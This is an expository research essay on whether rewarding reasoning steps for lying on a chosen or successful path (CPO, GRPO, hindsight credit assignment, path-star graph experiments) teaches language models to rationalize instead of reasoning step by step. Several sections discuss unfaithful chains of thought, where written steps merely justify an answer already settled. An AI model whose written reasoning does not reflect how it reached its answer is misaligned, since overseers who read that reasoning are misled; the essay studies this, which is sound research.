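# Whether rewarding reasoning steps for lying on the chosen path teaches models to rationalize

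## How a reasoning step comes to be rewarded for the path it lay on

Large language models tend to solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and a reasoning step in it is usually a sentence or a numbered line. Developers train models on these steps by collecting many, deciding which were good, and adjusting the model to write more like the good ones. Having people grade thousands of half-finished solutions is slow and expensive, so several training methods use path labels, which mark a step as good if it lay on the path that was finally chosen or on a path that reached the right answer.

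The arithmetic puzzle Game of 24 shows how reasoning steps get labeled by the path they lie on. The player has to combine four numbers, say 4, 9, 10 and 13, to make 24, using each once. Suppose a model proposes several opening steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. A third is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and these can't make 24. The model continues from 13 − 9 = 4, writes 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24, and the search stops. Path labels mark all three steps on that path as good and the rejected openings as bad. The label is right for 4 + 9 = 13 but wrong for 10 − 4 = 6, which starts the same solution with the first two steps swapped.

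A model trained on thousands of labels like these may learn to work problems out, with each step supplying something the answer needs, or it may learn to write the kind of steps that usually accompany a good answer while reaching the answer some other way. To state the difference exactly, we need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

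### Rewards, values and credit

The policy, π, is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Given a question x and the steps so far, which together form the state s, the model draws its next step from π(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁). An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected reward if the policy continues from there. When the reward is 1 or 0, this is the chance of success. Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking step a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage of step a is Q(s, a) − V(s).

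*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, using an ordinary chain of thought, solved 4 percent of Game of 24 puzzles, so the value at the start was about 0.04. Around 60 percent of its attempts had already failed after the first step. A position that can no longer be solved has a value of zero, so all the successes came from the other 40 percent of attempts, and the average value after a first step that kept the puzzle solvable was about 0.10. Such a step had an average advantage of about 0.06, while one that made the puzzle unsolvable had an advantage of about −0.04.

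Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. An outcome reward does not do this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of complete solutions to one question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token (word or word fragment) in that solution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. Reasoning on hard competition problems can run past 30,000 tokens. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, likewise criticizes uniform credit for ignoring which steps contributed to success or failure. One remedy is a process reward model, which scores individual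 steps. *InT* (2026) describes such a model as a step-level value function.

A path label applies to a single step, whereas GRPO applies one number to the whole response. But every step on the chosen path gets the same label, whether it solved the problem or only restated the question.

### Chain of Preference Optimization

The clearest instance of path labelling grew out of *Tree of Thoughts*, a way of using a model without training it. Yao and colleagues built a tree whose nodes are partial solutions, whereas an ordinary chain of thought follows a single sequence of steps. The model proposes several next steps and rates the resulting positions, and a search algorithm decides which to extend. In Game of 24, GPT-4 rated each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to reach 24. The search solved 74 percent of the puzzles when it kept the best five positions at every level, and still solved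 45 percent when it kept only one.

The ratings are guesses. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that they usually estimate the likelihood of success, whereas classical search algorithms estimate the remaining distance to the goal. Under this kind of pruning, a good branch that gets one poor rating is never reconsidered.

Searching a tree for every question is also slow. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, proposed to search only during training, and to teach the model to write directly the path that the search would have picked. Earlier methods had done this by fine-tuning on the chosen path alone. Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO) also makes use of the rejected steps:

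1. From each partial solution, the model writes 10 candidate next steps.
2. The same model rates every candidate. It writes a justification and then a verdict, "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point), and the method averages several such ratings.
3. The search keeps the five best candidates and extends them. It ends when a step contains the words "so the final answer is:".
4. Every step on the selected paths becomes a preferred step. Its siblings, the candidates that grew from the same partial solution and are on no selected path, become dispreferred.

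About 200 questions yield some 6,500 pairs of a preferred step and a dispreferred sibling. Training then applies a preference loss to each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_i^w \mid x, s_{i-1}^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_i^w \mid x, s_{i-1}^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_i^l \mid x, s_{i-1}^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_i^l \mid x, s_{i-1}^w)}\right)$$

$z_i^w$ is the preferred step, $z_i^l$ is its sibling, and $s_{i-1}^w$ is the reasoning that precedes both. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, so each fraction measures how much more likely training has made a step. The logistic function σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns that value into a penalty that shrinks as the preferred step becomes more likely relative to its sibling. The constant β, which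 CPO sets at 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Once the preferred step has become ten times more likely relative to its sibling, the loss has dropped only to about 0.58, so it can still fall much further.

The formula comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), where it was designed for human judgments of whole responses. The paper starts from a standard objective, maximizing reward minus β times a measure of drift from the reference model. The best policy for that objective has a closed form. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question, which cancels when two responses to the same question are compared. The model's own probability ratios can therefore replace a separate reward model. Each training update raises the probability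 of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with most weight on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly.

Two absences from this loss matter for everything that follows. It contains no correct answer. "Chosen" in CPO means chosen by the model's own ratings, and a path that ends in a wrong answer supplies preferred steps just as a right one does. In one of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the path from tree search has Edgar Allan Poe enlisting in the army in August 1827. He enlisted in May. Had that path served as training data, the false date would have carried the label "preferred". (Performance on a validation set did decide when training stopped, but it had no say in which steps the training rewarded.)

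The label also leaves out the step's own rating, which reflects how promising the step looked when the model wrote it. The method uses ratings at intermediate steps only to decide which candidates to extend. In the illustration that accompanies the method, a step with a score of 23 is preferred over a sibling with a score of 32 because the chosen path ran through the lower-scoring step.

### What the training achieved

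Zhang and colleagues tested CPO on seven datasets: three of questions that need several facts (Bamboogle, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA), three of fact verification (Fever, Feverous and VitaminC) and one of arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The models were Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average over the untrained models' chain of thought, and by 9.7 points at best. The comparison with the alternatives, as average accuracy over the seven datasets in percent, looks like this:

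| Model | Tree search for every question | Fine-tuning on the chosen path only | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.1 | 38.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 45.8 | 49.1 |

For two of the three models, the trained version matches or beats the tree search that produced its training data, without searching. Tree search took 57.5 times as long per question on average. With the smaller Llama 2, it took 1,749 seconds per question, compared with 38 for the trained model.

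So the labels carry some kind of useful information. Zhang and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time in ablations that give hints about which kind, but the main ones tested Llama 2 7B on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so each question is worth 0.8 points.

One ablation compared three ways of choosing the dispreferred steps: only the lowest-rated sibling, all siblings rated below the preferred step, or all siblings regardless of rating. The results hardly differed, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the chosen path separates good steps from bad better than the ratings do. The experiment does not establish this, because all three versions took the preferred step from the chosen path. No version used the highest-rated step instead, so the experiment never directly compared selecting preferred steps by path with selecting them by rating.

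In another ablation, accuracy rose as the share of preferred steps with a dispreferred partner increased from zero to 100%. Training on pairs from fewer than 80 questions left the model less accurate than no training, while pairs from 120 questions improved it and accuracy levelled off beyond that. Repeating the cycle of search and training raised accuracy by 4 points over two rounds, but further training lowered it. Zhang and colleagues suspect the decline came from the model's outputs becoming less varied, which leaves a search less to choose from.

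The most informative comparison replaced pairs of steps with pairs of whole paths. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percent, to below that of plain fine-tuning on the chosen path. This happened because two paths from one tree often begin with the same text. The probability of that text appears in both halves of the loss formula, so its gradient cancels and only the tokens after the paths split are trained. On Bamboogle, the shared opening made up 28 percent of the length. Zhang and colleagues treat the cancellation as a defect, and it evidently did hurt accuracy. But it has some logic as credit assignment, because text that the winning and losing paths share cannot be the reason one of them won. CPO rewards those shared steps anyway, by comparing each with its own siblings.

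CPO is now dated because its models are small and old, and because explicit search over steps has lost much of its appeal for models that already have long training in reasoning. *HyPER* (2026) reports a small test on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, in which a Qwen3 reasoning model scored 83.3 percent by sampling whole solutions and taking the most common answer. When made to use tree search instead, the model scored 80.0 percent with 8 branches and the same 83.3 percent with 16.

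Later work has continued to train models on chosen paths. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses preferences between steps at the nodes of a tree, for models that act through tools. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) describes searching on each problem, then fine-tuning on every step of the best path found, and notes that a preference loss would also work. The search selects that path by an explicit score for its end state, which is more reliable than a model's opinion of its own work, but the steps are still rewarded for being on the path.

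### Three practices called hindsight

All of this involves judging steps after the event, so "hindsight" is the natural word for it. But the same word covers practices that differ in what the model could see when it wrote the step, which is the difference that matters here.

In CPO, the model generates each step from only the question and the earlier steps. It writes 13 − 9 = 4 before it is clear whether that step leads to a solution. The step is labeled later, so hindsight affects its label but not its wording.

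In answer-visible generation, the model's input includes the correct answer or a full solution while the model writes or scores the steps. The model can then word the steps themselves to fit a known conclusion, which makes this the practice closest to rationalization in the everyday sense.

Hindsight credit assignment is a way of reweighting credit once the result is known, and it comes from general reinforcement learning: Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), introduced it. The central object is the hindsight distribution, h, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines as the likelihood that the agent took a given action in a given state, given that it later reached a particular state. The method compares this with the policy's original probability for the action. Where the later event is success, Bayes' rule shows what the comparison measures:

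$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, the right-hand side is Q(s, a) divided by V(s). In the GPT-4 attempts at Game of 24, an opening that left the puzzle solvable has an average ratio of 0.10 to 0.04, or 2.5, and one that made it unsolvable has a ratio of zero. A filler step, such as a restatement of the question, doesn't change the chance of success, so its ratio is exactly 1. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version of the method that assigns credit of 1 − π/h, which is zero for a filler step, whereas a path label can't distinguish filler from a step that raises the chance of success.

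But nobody knows h for a language model, and estimates of it can blur the line between the practices. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that act over many turns, for instance in simulated households and online shops. The method inserts the successful outcome into the prompt, measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took, and divides that probability by the average over all the actions in the attempt. The scoring is therefore answer-visible, even though the model wrote the actions blind. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 73.8 percent in the shop and 91.4 percent in the household, compared with 66.1 and 77.6 percent for GRPO.

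Tan and colleagues want to suppress redundant steps that merely "happened to occur on the path to success", a good description of the problem with path labels. But as a safeguard, their method cancels every negative hindsight correction in a successful attempt. A useless step in such an attempt therefore gets no bonus but keeps the uniform credit GRPO would have given it.

*TreeHCA* (2026) brings the ratio back to tree search, using it to choose which branches to extend and using its inverse to correct the credit for that selective sampling. Zhang's survey cautions that all such ratios predict success, but are evidence of a causal contribution only after someone has checked them against an intervention by returning to the same state, taking a different action, and comparing the results.

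### Rationalization and stepwise reasoning

Stepwise reasoning and rationalization, the two things a model might learn from path labels, also differ in how changing a written step affects the answer. A model reasoning stepwise uses the written steps to reach its answer, so changing a needed step would change the answer. When a model rationalizes, it has already settled on an answer and writes steps to justify it, so the steps do not help produce the answer.

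In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causal structures. In a causal chain, the question leads to the steps and the steps lead to the answer. In a common-cause structure, the question leads to the steps and the answer separately, and the steps explain a belief the model already holds. To find out which structure applies, they replace the written steps with random ones and check whether accuracy falls. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 4.0 percent on multiplication, but only from 99.8 to 99.4 percent on addition. Suggesting a wrong answer in the question lowered its accuracy on addition to 82.6 percent.

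The model was the same in both tests and its steps looked similar, so whether a model rationalizes depends on the particular answer and task. Fu and colleagues expect most real behaviour to be a mixture. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) treat an answer's dependence on the reasoning as a matter of degree. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, force the model to answer at once, and measure how far the probability of its original answer shifts. They call the average shift the causal importance of the reasoning, and they read a value near zero as a sign that the model had effectively decided before it began to write. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) applies the same logic between steps, counting a later step as dependent on an earlier one if removing only the earlier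 one changes the later one's meaning.

None of these definitions depends on whether a step is true. A model can reason stepwise but badly, for example by writing 13 − 9 = 5 and carrying the 5 forward to a wrong total. It can also rationalize with correct steps, if it arrives at (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) all at once and then writes three correct equations to present it.

Human annotators often find unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers and faithful reasoning behind wrong ones. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether nearly 1,200 chains of thought reflected how the model had reached its answer. They rated 185 of the 790 chains with a correct answer as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with a wrong answer as faithful. The exact proportions deserve little weight, because the experts judged from the text alone, without intervening on the model, and counted broken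 logic as well as rationalization as unfaithful. But the lack of a tight link between correct answers and faithful reasoning is harder to dismiss.

One of the printed examples from CPO shows that the text alone can't settle whether a reasoning step produced the answer. The question asks when the author of "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army. After training, the model writes that Poe died on October 7, 1849, then that he enlisted on May 27, 1827, and gives the enlistment date as its answer. Both statements are true and the answer is right. The date of death is filler, and deleting it would presumably change nothing. The enlistment step may have produced the answer, or it may have spelled out a date the model was going to give anyway. Finding out would require removing or altering that step and asking again. Zhang and colleagues instead measured accuracy, word overlap with the reference answers,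 and speed.

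## The case that path labels teach rationalization

The case that path labels teach rationalization draws on several researchers rather than a single school, and most of them set out to answer other questions, such as why models fail at hard mathematics or whether predicting one token at a time can teach planning. The combined argument is that path labels reward steps that no one could identify until a search had finished. A model trained on those steps learns what the result of a search looks like without learning to search. On a new problem, it guesses the hard part, or settles it through internal computation that never appears in the text, and then writes the kind of steps that usually follow.

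### A finished path leaves out the search

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, claim that written solutions to hard problems do not show the process that produced them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points and turns clockwise until it touches another point, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to decide whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof that such a line exists takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of contestants found it. It starts by choosing a line with about half the points on each side. The reason for that choice becomes clear only after one understands how the line moves, so the writer must have worked out the rest of the proof before writing its first sentence.

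Xiang and colleagues describe the real process behind such a solution as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

where q is the question, the s's are the written steps and a is the answer. The z's are the thoughts that the solution leaves out, including trials and dead ends. They call this hidden part the Meta Chain-of-Thought. As a probability, the process is

$$p(a, s_1, \dots, s_n \mid q) \propto \int p(a, s_1, \dots, s_n \mid z_1, \dots, z_K, q) \prod_{t=1}^{K} p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, q)\, dz$$

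The integral adds up every train of hidden thought, z, that could have led to this solution. The steps and the answer emerge together, and both depend on z. This is close to the common-cause structure that Fu and colleagues contrast with a causal chain. In that causal sense, someone who writes a polished proof is already rationalizing, even if the proof is sound. A path taken from a search tree has a similar history. In Game of 24, the finished text opens with 13 − 9 = 4 and omits the step 4 + 9 = 13, which was tried and did not lead to a solution.

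The evidence that this omission harms models is only suggestive. On HARP, a benchmark of competition mathematics, most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, were the exception, and their lead generally grew with the difficulty of the problem. But the o1 models differed from the other models in many ways besides length.

The argument is also inherently limited. Xiang and colleagues accept that textbook solutions to simple problems, such as school algebra, do show how to find the answer. A model can also learn to write a text without repeating the process that produced it. It writes from left to right, and the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones. Once a model has written 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6, it can get 24 from those steps, even if the search behind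 the training text found the ending first. The missing search makes it difficult to choose the first steps.

Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO) gives a model more information than a finished proof does, because its loss also includes the rejected openings. But the model still never learns to write out a search. Xiang and colleagues propose to fix that by training on text that includes the search and its dead ends, then applying reinforcement learning. The omission argument is much weaker against a model that writes down its false starts.

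### Every comparison follows a chosen prefix

The second argument concerns what a model sees while it trains. Ordinary training on a written solution, known as teacher forcing, maximizes

$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where p is the prompt and rᵢ is the i-th token of the given solution. Everything to the right of the bar comes from the prompt or the given solution, never from the model. When the model later works alone, its own tokens take that place. If it makes an error in one token out of 100, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87 percent, and training has not shown it how to continue from there.

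CPO has the same gap. Every probability in its loss is conditional on earlier reasoning from the chosen path. Suppose a path in Game of 24 has reached the numbers 4, 4 and 10. The loss can train the model to prefer 10 − 4 = 6 over 4 + 4 = 8. But no preference pair starts after 4 + 4 = 8, where the remaining 8 and 10 cannot make 24. The right move there is to go back, which chosen paths never do. The earlier reasoning on a chosen path can also be wrong, so later preferred steps can build on an error.

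This gap makes a model brittle, but a model that builds on its own mistakes is still reasoning step by step. The mistakes may also matter less than the arithmetic suggests. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) looked for compounding errors in a route-finding puzzle and found very few. Given the right first move, a small model completed even routes of length 40 with almost no loss of accuracy.

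One fix is to let the model write the prefixes itself. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each math problem 100 times and kept up to four correct solutions. Training on these worked as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the benefit came because the model could fit its own text more easily.

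But adding more of these solutions stopped helping, and on grade-school problems it eventually hurt. Setlur and colleagues blamed wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that reached the right answer. To test this, they took correct solutions, inserted steps that usually led the model astray, and trained on the result. The new model did worse than the one that had generated the solutions, and it often wrote more of the bad steps. If every step on the path earns the same credit, a solution that contains a mistake and a recovery gives the model practice in making the mistake as well as in recovering from it.

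### The first choice in a path-star graph

The third argument is that when training supplies the earlier steps, the later ones become so easy to predict that the model never learns to make the hard choice at the start. This argument has the best experiment supporting it, using a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to isolate the effect.

A path-star graph has a central start node with several separate arms. For example, a graph might have two arms, 12 → 40 → 7 → 31 and 12 → 5 → 88 → 19. The prompt lists the six connections in random order, then names the start, 12, and the goal, 31. The model has to write the route 12, 40, 7, 31. This is simple to work out backwards, because the only connection into 31 comes from 7, and the only connection into 7 comes from 40. The model could trace the route this way internally and then write it out forwards.

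Teacher forcing lets the model use an easier method. When the model has to predict 7, the training text already includes 40, so the model can look up the connection that starts at 40 and ignore the goal. This works for every node except the first one after the start, where the connections to 40 and 5 look equally good. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

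They trained three models on 200,000 examples each: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. New node labels in each graph prevented the models from memorizing routes. All three ended up at about the accuracy of a random guess between the arms. The results for GPT-2 Large, on routes of five nodes including the start, were as follows, in percent:

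| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of arm | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Route hidden during training | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Route written backwards | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

To remove the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the route in the model's input with dummy tokens but still had it predict every node. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the graphs, learning the nodes nearest the goal first. But the method failed with 20 arms or with routes of 20 nodes, the small transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none. Writing the route backwards worked far more widely, because every node then follows from the one before.

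The row for the first node alone shows that the model could not learn the opening choice even when it had no later nodes to predict. Choosing the first node correctly requires chaining several lookups, and one wrong lookup spoils the result, so learning only some of them doesn't help. The later nodes could have taught the lookups one at a time, but the model learns to predict those nodes with the shortcut instead. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously difficult with this kind of training.

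Path labels give one difficult choice the same credit as the several steps that follow from it almost automatically, so a model can do well on most of the steps without learning to make the difficult choice.

But the failing models do not rationalize, if rationalizing means writing steps that don't influence the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan also supplied a random first node and let the models continue. On graphs with up to 10 arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end in 96 to 100 percent of cases, even when the prompt named a different goal, so changing one written step changed the destination. The successful model that trained on dummy tokens is closer to rationalizing in this sense. When it solves a new puzzle, it also receives dummy tokens in place of its own output, so no node it writes can affect the next.

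The experiment does support a weaker claim, that an orderly sequence of steps can follow an opening chosen for no reason. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would similarly introduce arbitrary conflicts and then contrive resolutions to them. That would be rationalization in the everyday sense, but they did not test the conjecture. They also caution that they did not try very large models and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

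### The dispute over the explanation

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but doubted that teacher forcing caused it. If the model can't learn the first node even on its own, the main question is why the goal doesn't give it enough information to find the arm, and the shortcut is secondary. Frydenlund suspected that shuffling the connections caused the problem. When he kept each arm's connections in order and put the question before the graph, the model learned the task in all 11 runs for every size from two to five arms, even with teacher forcing and the shortcut still in place.

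That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in this layout the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Better evidence came from showing the same graph several times with different goals, which discourages a model from relying on coincidences. With the connections still shuffled, an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before writing, learned the task in up to 5 of 11 runs, while decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, never learned it.

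In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got decoder-only models to learn small path-star graphs through several modest changes to training. One hid or replaced some of the route's nodes in the input, another picked the goal from anywhere along an arm, and a third mixed arms of different lengths. The last two leave the shortcut fully available, so the models didn't need it removed to learn the task. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they break the problem into parts. When the goal is two steps from the start, finding the first node takes a single backward lookup. At three steps it takes two, and the model can build on what it has already learned. In the original task every goal is equally far away, so the easy cases never occur.

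None of his methods worked well as the graphs grew, and under conditions closer to the original experiment only 3 of 20 runs with varied goals succeeded. Still, his results suggest that the problem is training data that lacks easier versions of the hard choice, rather than path-following in general. Collections of mathematics problems usually contain many easier versions.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On a two-armed graph, ordinary training stayed at 50 percent regardless of how much data they added, while a model also trained to predict one token further ahead reached 100 percent. They then replaced the arms with a binary tree that branches at every node along the route, so the model could no longer infer the next node from the previous one alone. Ordinary training now improved with more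 data, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so the shortcut is not the only obstacle.

The same experiments included Countdown, which is a general version of Game of 24 and therefore much closer to the puzzles that path labels come from. With ordinary training, models solved 60.3 percent of the Countdown problems, and predicting seven tokens ahead raised that only to 64.9 percent. On logical satisfiability problems, the corresponding figures were 10.4 and 87.5 percent. How badly a model learns the opening choice evidently depends on the task, and Game of 24 seems to be one of the milder cases.

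A model can also learn to write part of its plan before it commits to a route. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later stretch of the route into the training text just before the first node, and otherwise trained as usual. Accuracy on five-node routes with 2, 5 and 20 arms rose from 50, 20 and 5 percent to 100 percent in all three cases. On ten-node routes, the model still only guessed when it answered directly, but it reached 91 percent when it first wrote its own subgoal. The added text helps the model produce the answer, but a training path that starts with the first correct move can't include any text before that move.

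### Rewarding a model's own paths

All of these models imitated routes supplied by someone else. A model rewarded for its own successful attempts might avoid the problem, and theory partly supports this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple form of reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, this method has the same loss as fine-tuning on the correct paths among the model's own samples.

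The reward's advantage over imitation therefore comes from exploration, not from crediting individual steps more finely. A fixed set of paths teaches the model how often each next node followed a given current node and goal, whereas a model that keeps generating attempts can discover correct paths missing from the original data. But this training also made the model's outputs less varied, and they kept narrowing even after it had solved every training problem.

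Exploration does not correct a model that has already learned the path-star shortcut. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied several standard methods to such models. REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, left accuracy at or below random guessing. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the source of CPO's loss, reduced accuracy to zero by making both the preferred and rejected paths less likely. *PITA* (2025) also found that REINFORCE and DPO did no better than guessing.

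Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is hard to unlearn. These models already predict every node after the first with near certainty, so rewarding a successful route can change little except the first choice. A more specific reason may therefore be that the models again have to learn the first node alone, which GPT-2 Large had failed to do.

Their own method succeeded with almost perfect accuracy. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second model to predict the eventual reward from each partial route. These predictions then guide the choice of the next node. The second model learns from positions all along the route. Success or failure is easy to see at the late positions, so they may provide the easier cases that the first choice lacks.

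The DPO test compared whole routes. CPO would compare the correct first node directly with the wrong ones, so the training would at least target the choice that matters. That would probably not be enough, because GPT-2 Large was also trained with the correct first node as its only target and still guessed.

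## The case that path labels teach stepwise reasoning

The reply from reinforcement learning is that a model attempting a problem on its own writes each step before anyone has checked the answer, so it can't have worded the step to fit the label. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. A useless step sometimes benefits because it appeared in a successful attempt, but it also appears in failed ones, and over many attempts the gains and losses cancel. On average, training favours the steps that make success more likely.

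### What the label averages to

A short derivation makes this exact. Let τ be a complete attempt at a question, with the answer as its last step, and let R(τ) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the policy's probabilities for all the steps. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the direction in which J rises fastest is

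$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid s_{i-1}) \right]$$

with $s_{i-1}$ for the question and the earlier steps. Each gradient inside the sum is the direction that makes step $z_i$ more likely, and its weight is the reward of the whole attempt. That weight is a path label: 1 for every step on a path that reached the right answer and 0 for every step on a path that did not.

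For a single step, averaging R over all the ways the attempt could continue gives Q(s, z). Subtracting a baseline b(s), which may depend on the text so far but not on the step itself, changes nothing on average, because

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

With V(s) as the baseline, the gradient becomes

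$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_i \big(Q(s_{i-1}, z_i) - V(s_{i-1})\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid s_{i-1}) \right]$$

The crude label has averaged out to the advantage. Ronald Williams published the core of this result in 1992, along with the algorithm REINFORCE.

GPT-4's attempts at Game of 24 illustrate the cancellation. With its success rate of 0.04 as the baseline, each step in a successful attempt gets 0.96 and each step in a failed one gets −0.04. When an opening leaves the puzzle solvable, about 10 percent of attempts succeed, so the opening averages 0.10 × 0.96 − 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.06. An opening that makes the puzzle unsolvable always gets −0.04. Restating the question leaves the chance of success at 0.04, so it averages 0.04 × 0.96 − 0.96 × 0.04 = 0. These averages equal the steps' advantages, although single attempts vary widely around them.

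One reason to read these averages causally is that the model draws each step at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text so far, much like random assignment in a medical trial. If many attempts are identical up to some point, and those that continue with a certain step succeed more often than the rest, that step must have made the difference. A step that adds nothing to an answer the model would have given anyway has an advantage of zero, so on average training neither strengthens nor weakens it.

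### Conditions that path labels often break

The derivation requires attempts sampled from the current model, because it weights each attempt by the probability that model gives it. Attempts from an earlier version of the model meet this requirement less well as training continues. Tree search departs from it further, because pruning makes a path's chance of entering the training data depend on the search as well as the model. Corrections exist, such as the inverse ratio in TreeHCA, but Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO) uses none.

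The reward also has to meet a practical standard set out in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026): it may be imperfect, but optimizing it must improve the real task. Even in mathematics, an automatic checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. CPO falls well short of this standard because the model's own ratings determine which path counts as chosen. At best, such labels favour steps that lead to positions the model rates highly. The guarantee therefore applies much better to path labels from checked answers than to those from a search.

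Finally, the baseline must not depend on the step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) nearly meets this condition. Its group average includes the attempt's own reward, but in a group of eight that only shrinks the average update by an eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each question counts.

### From likelier success to correct reasoning

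A step can raise the chance of a right answer without being sound. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, try to close this gap with one assumption. They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Correct chains lead to a right answer with probability α and flawed ones with probability β, and they assume that α is larger. If a share p of the model's chains is correct, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

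$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for a correct chain} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for a flawed one}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that a fifth of the chains are correct, that they reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and that flawed chains reach it 30 percent of the time. Correct chains then have an average advantage of about 0.97 and flawed ones about −0.24, even though most of the successful attempts contain flawed reasoning.

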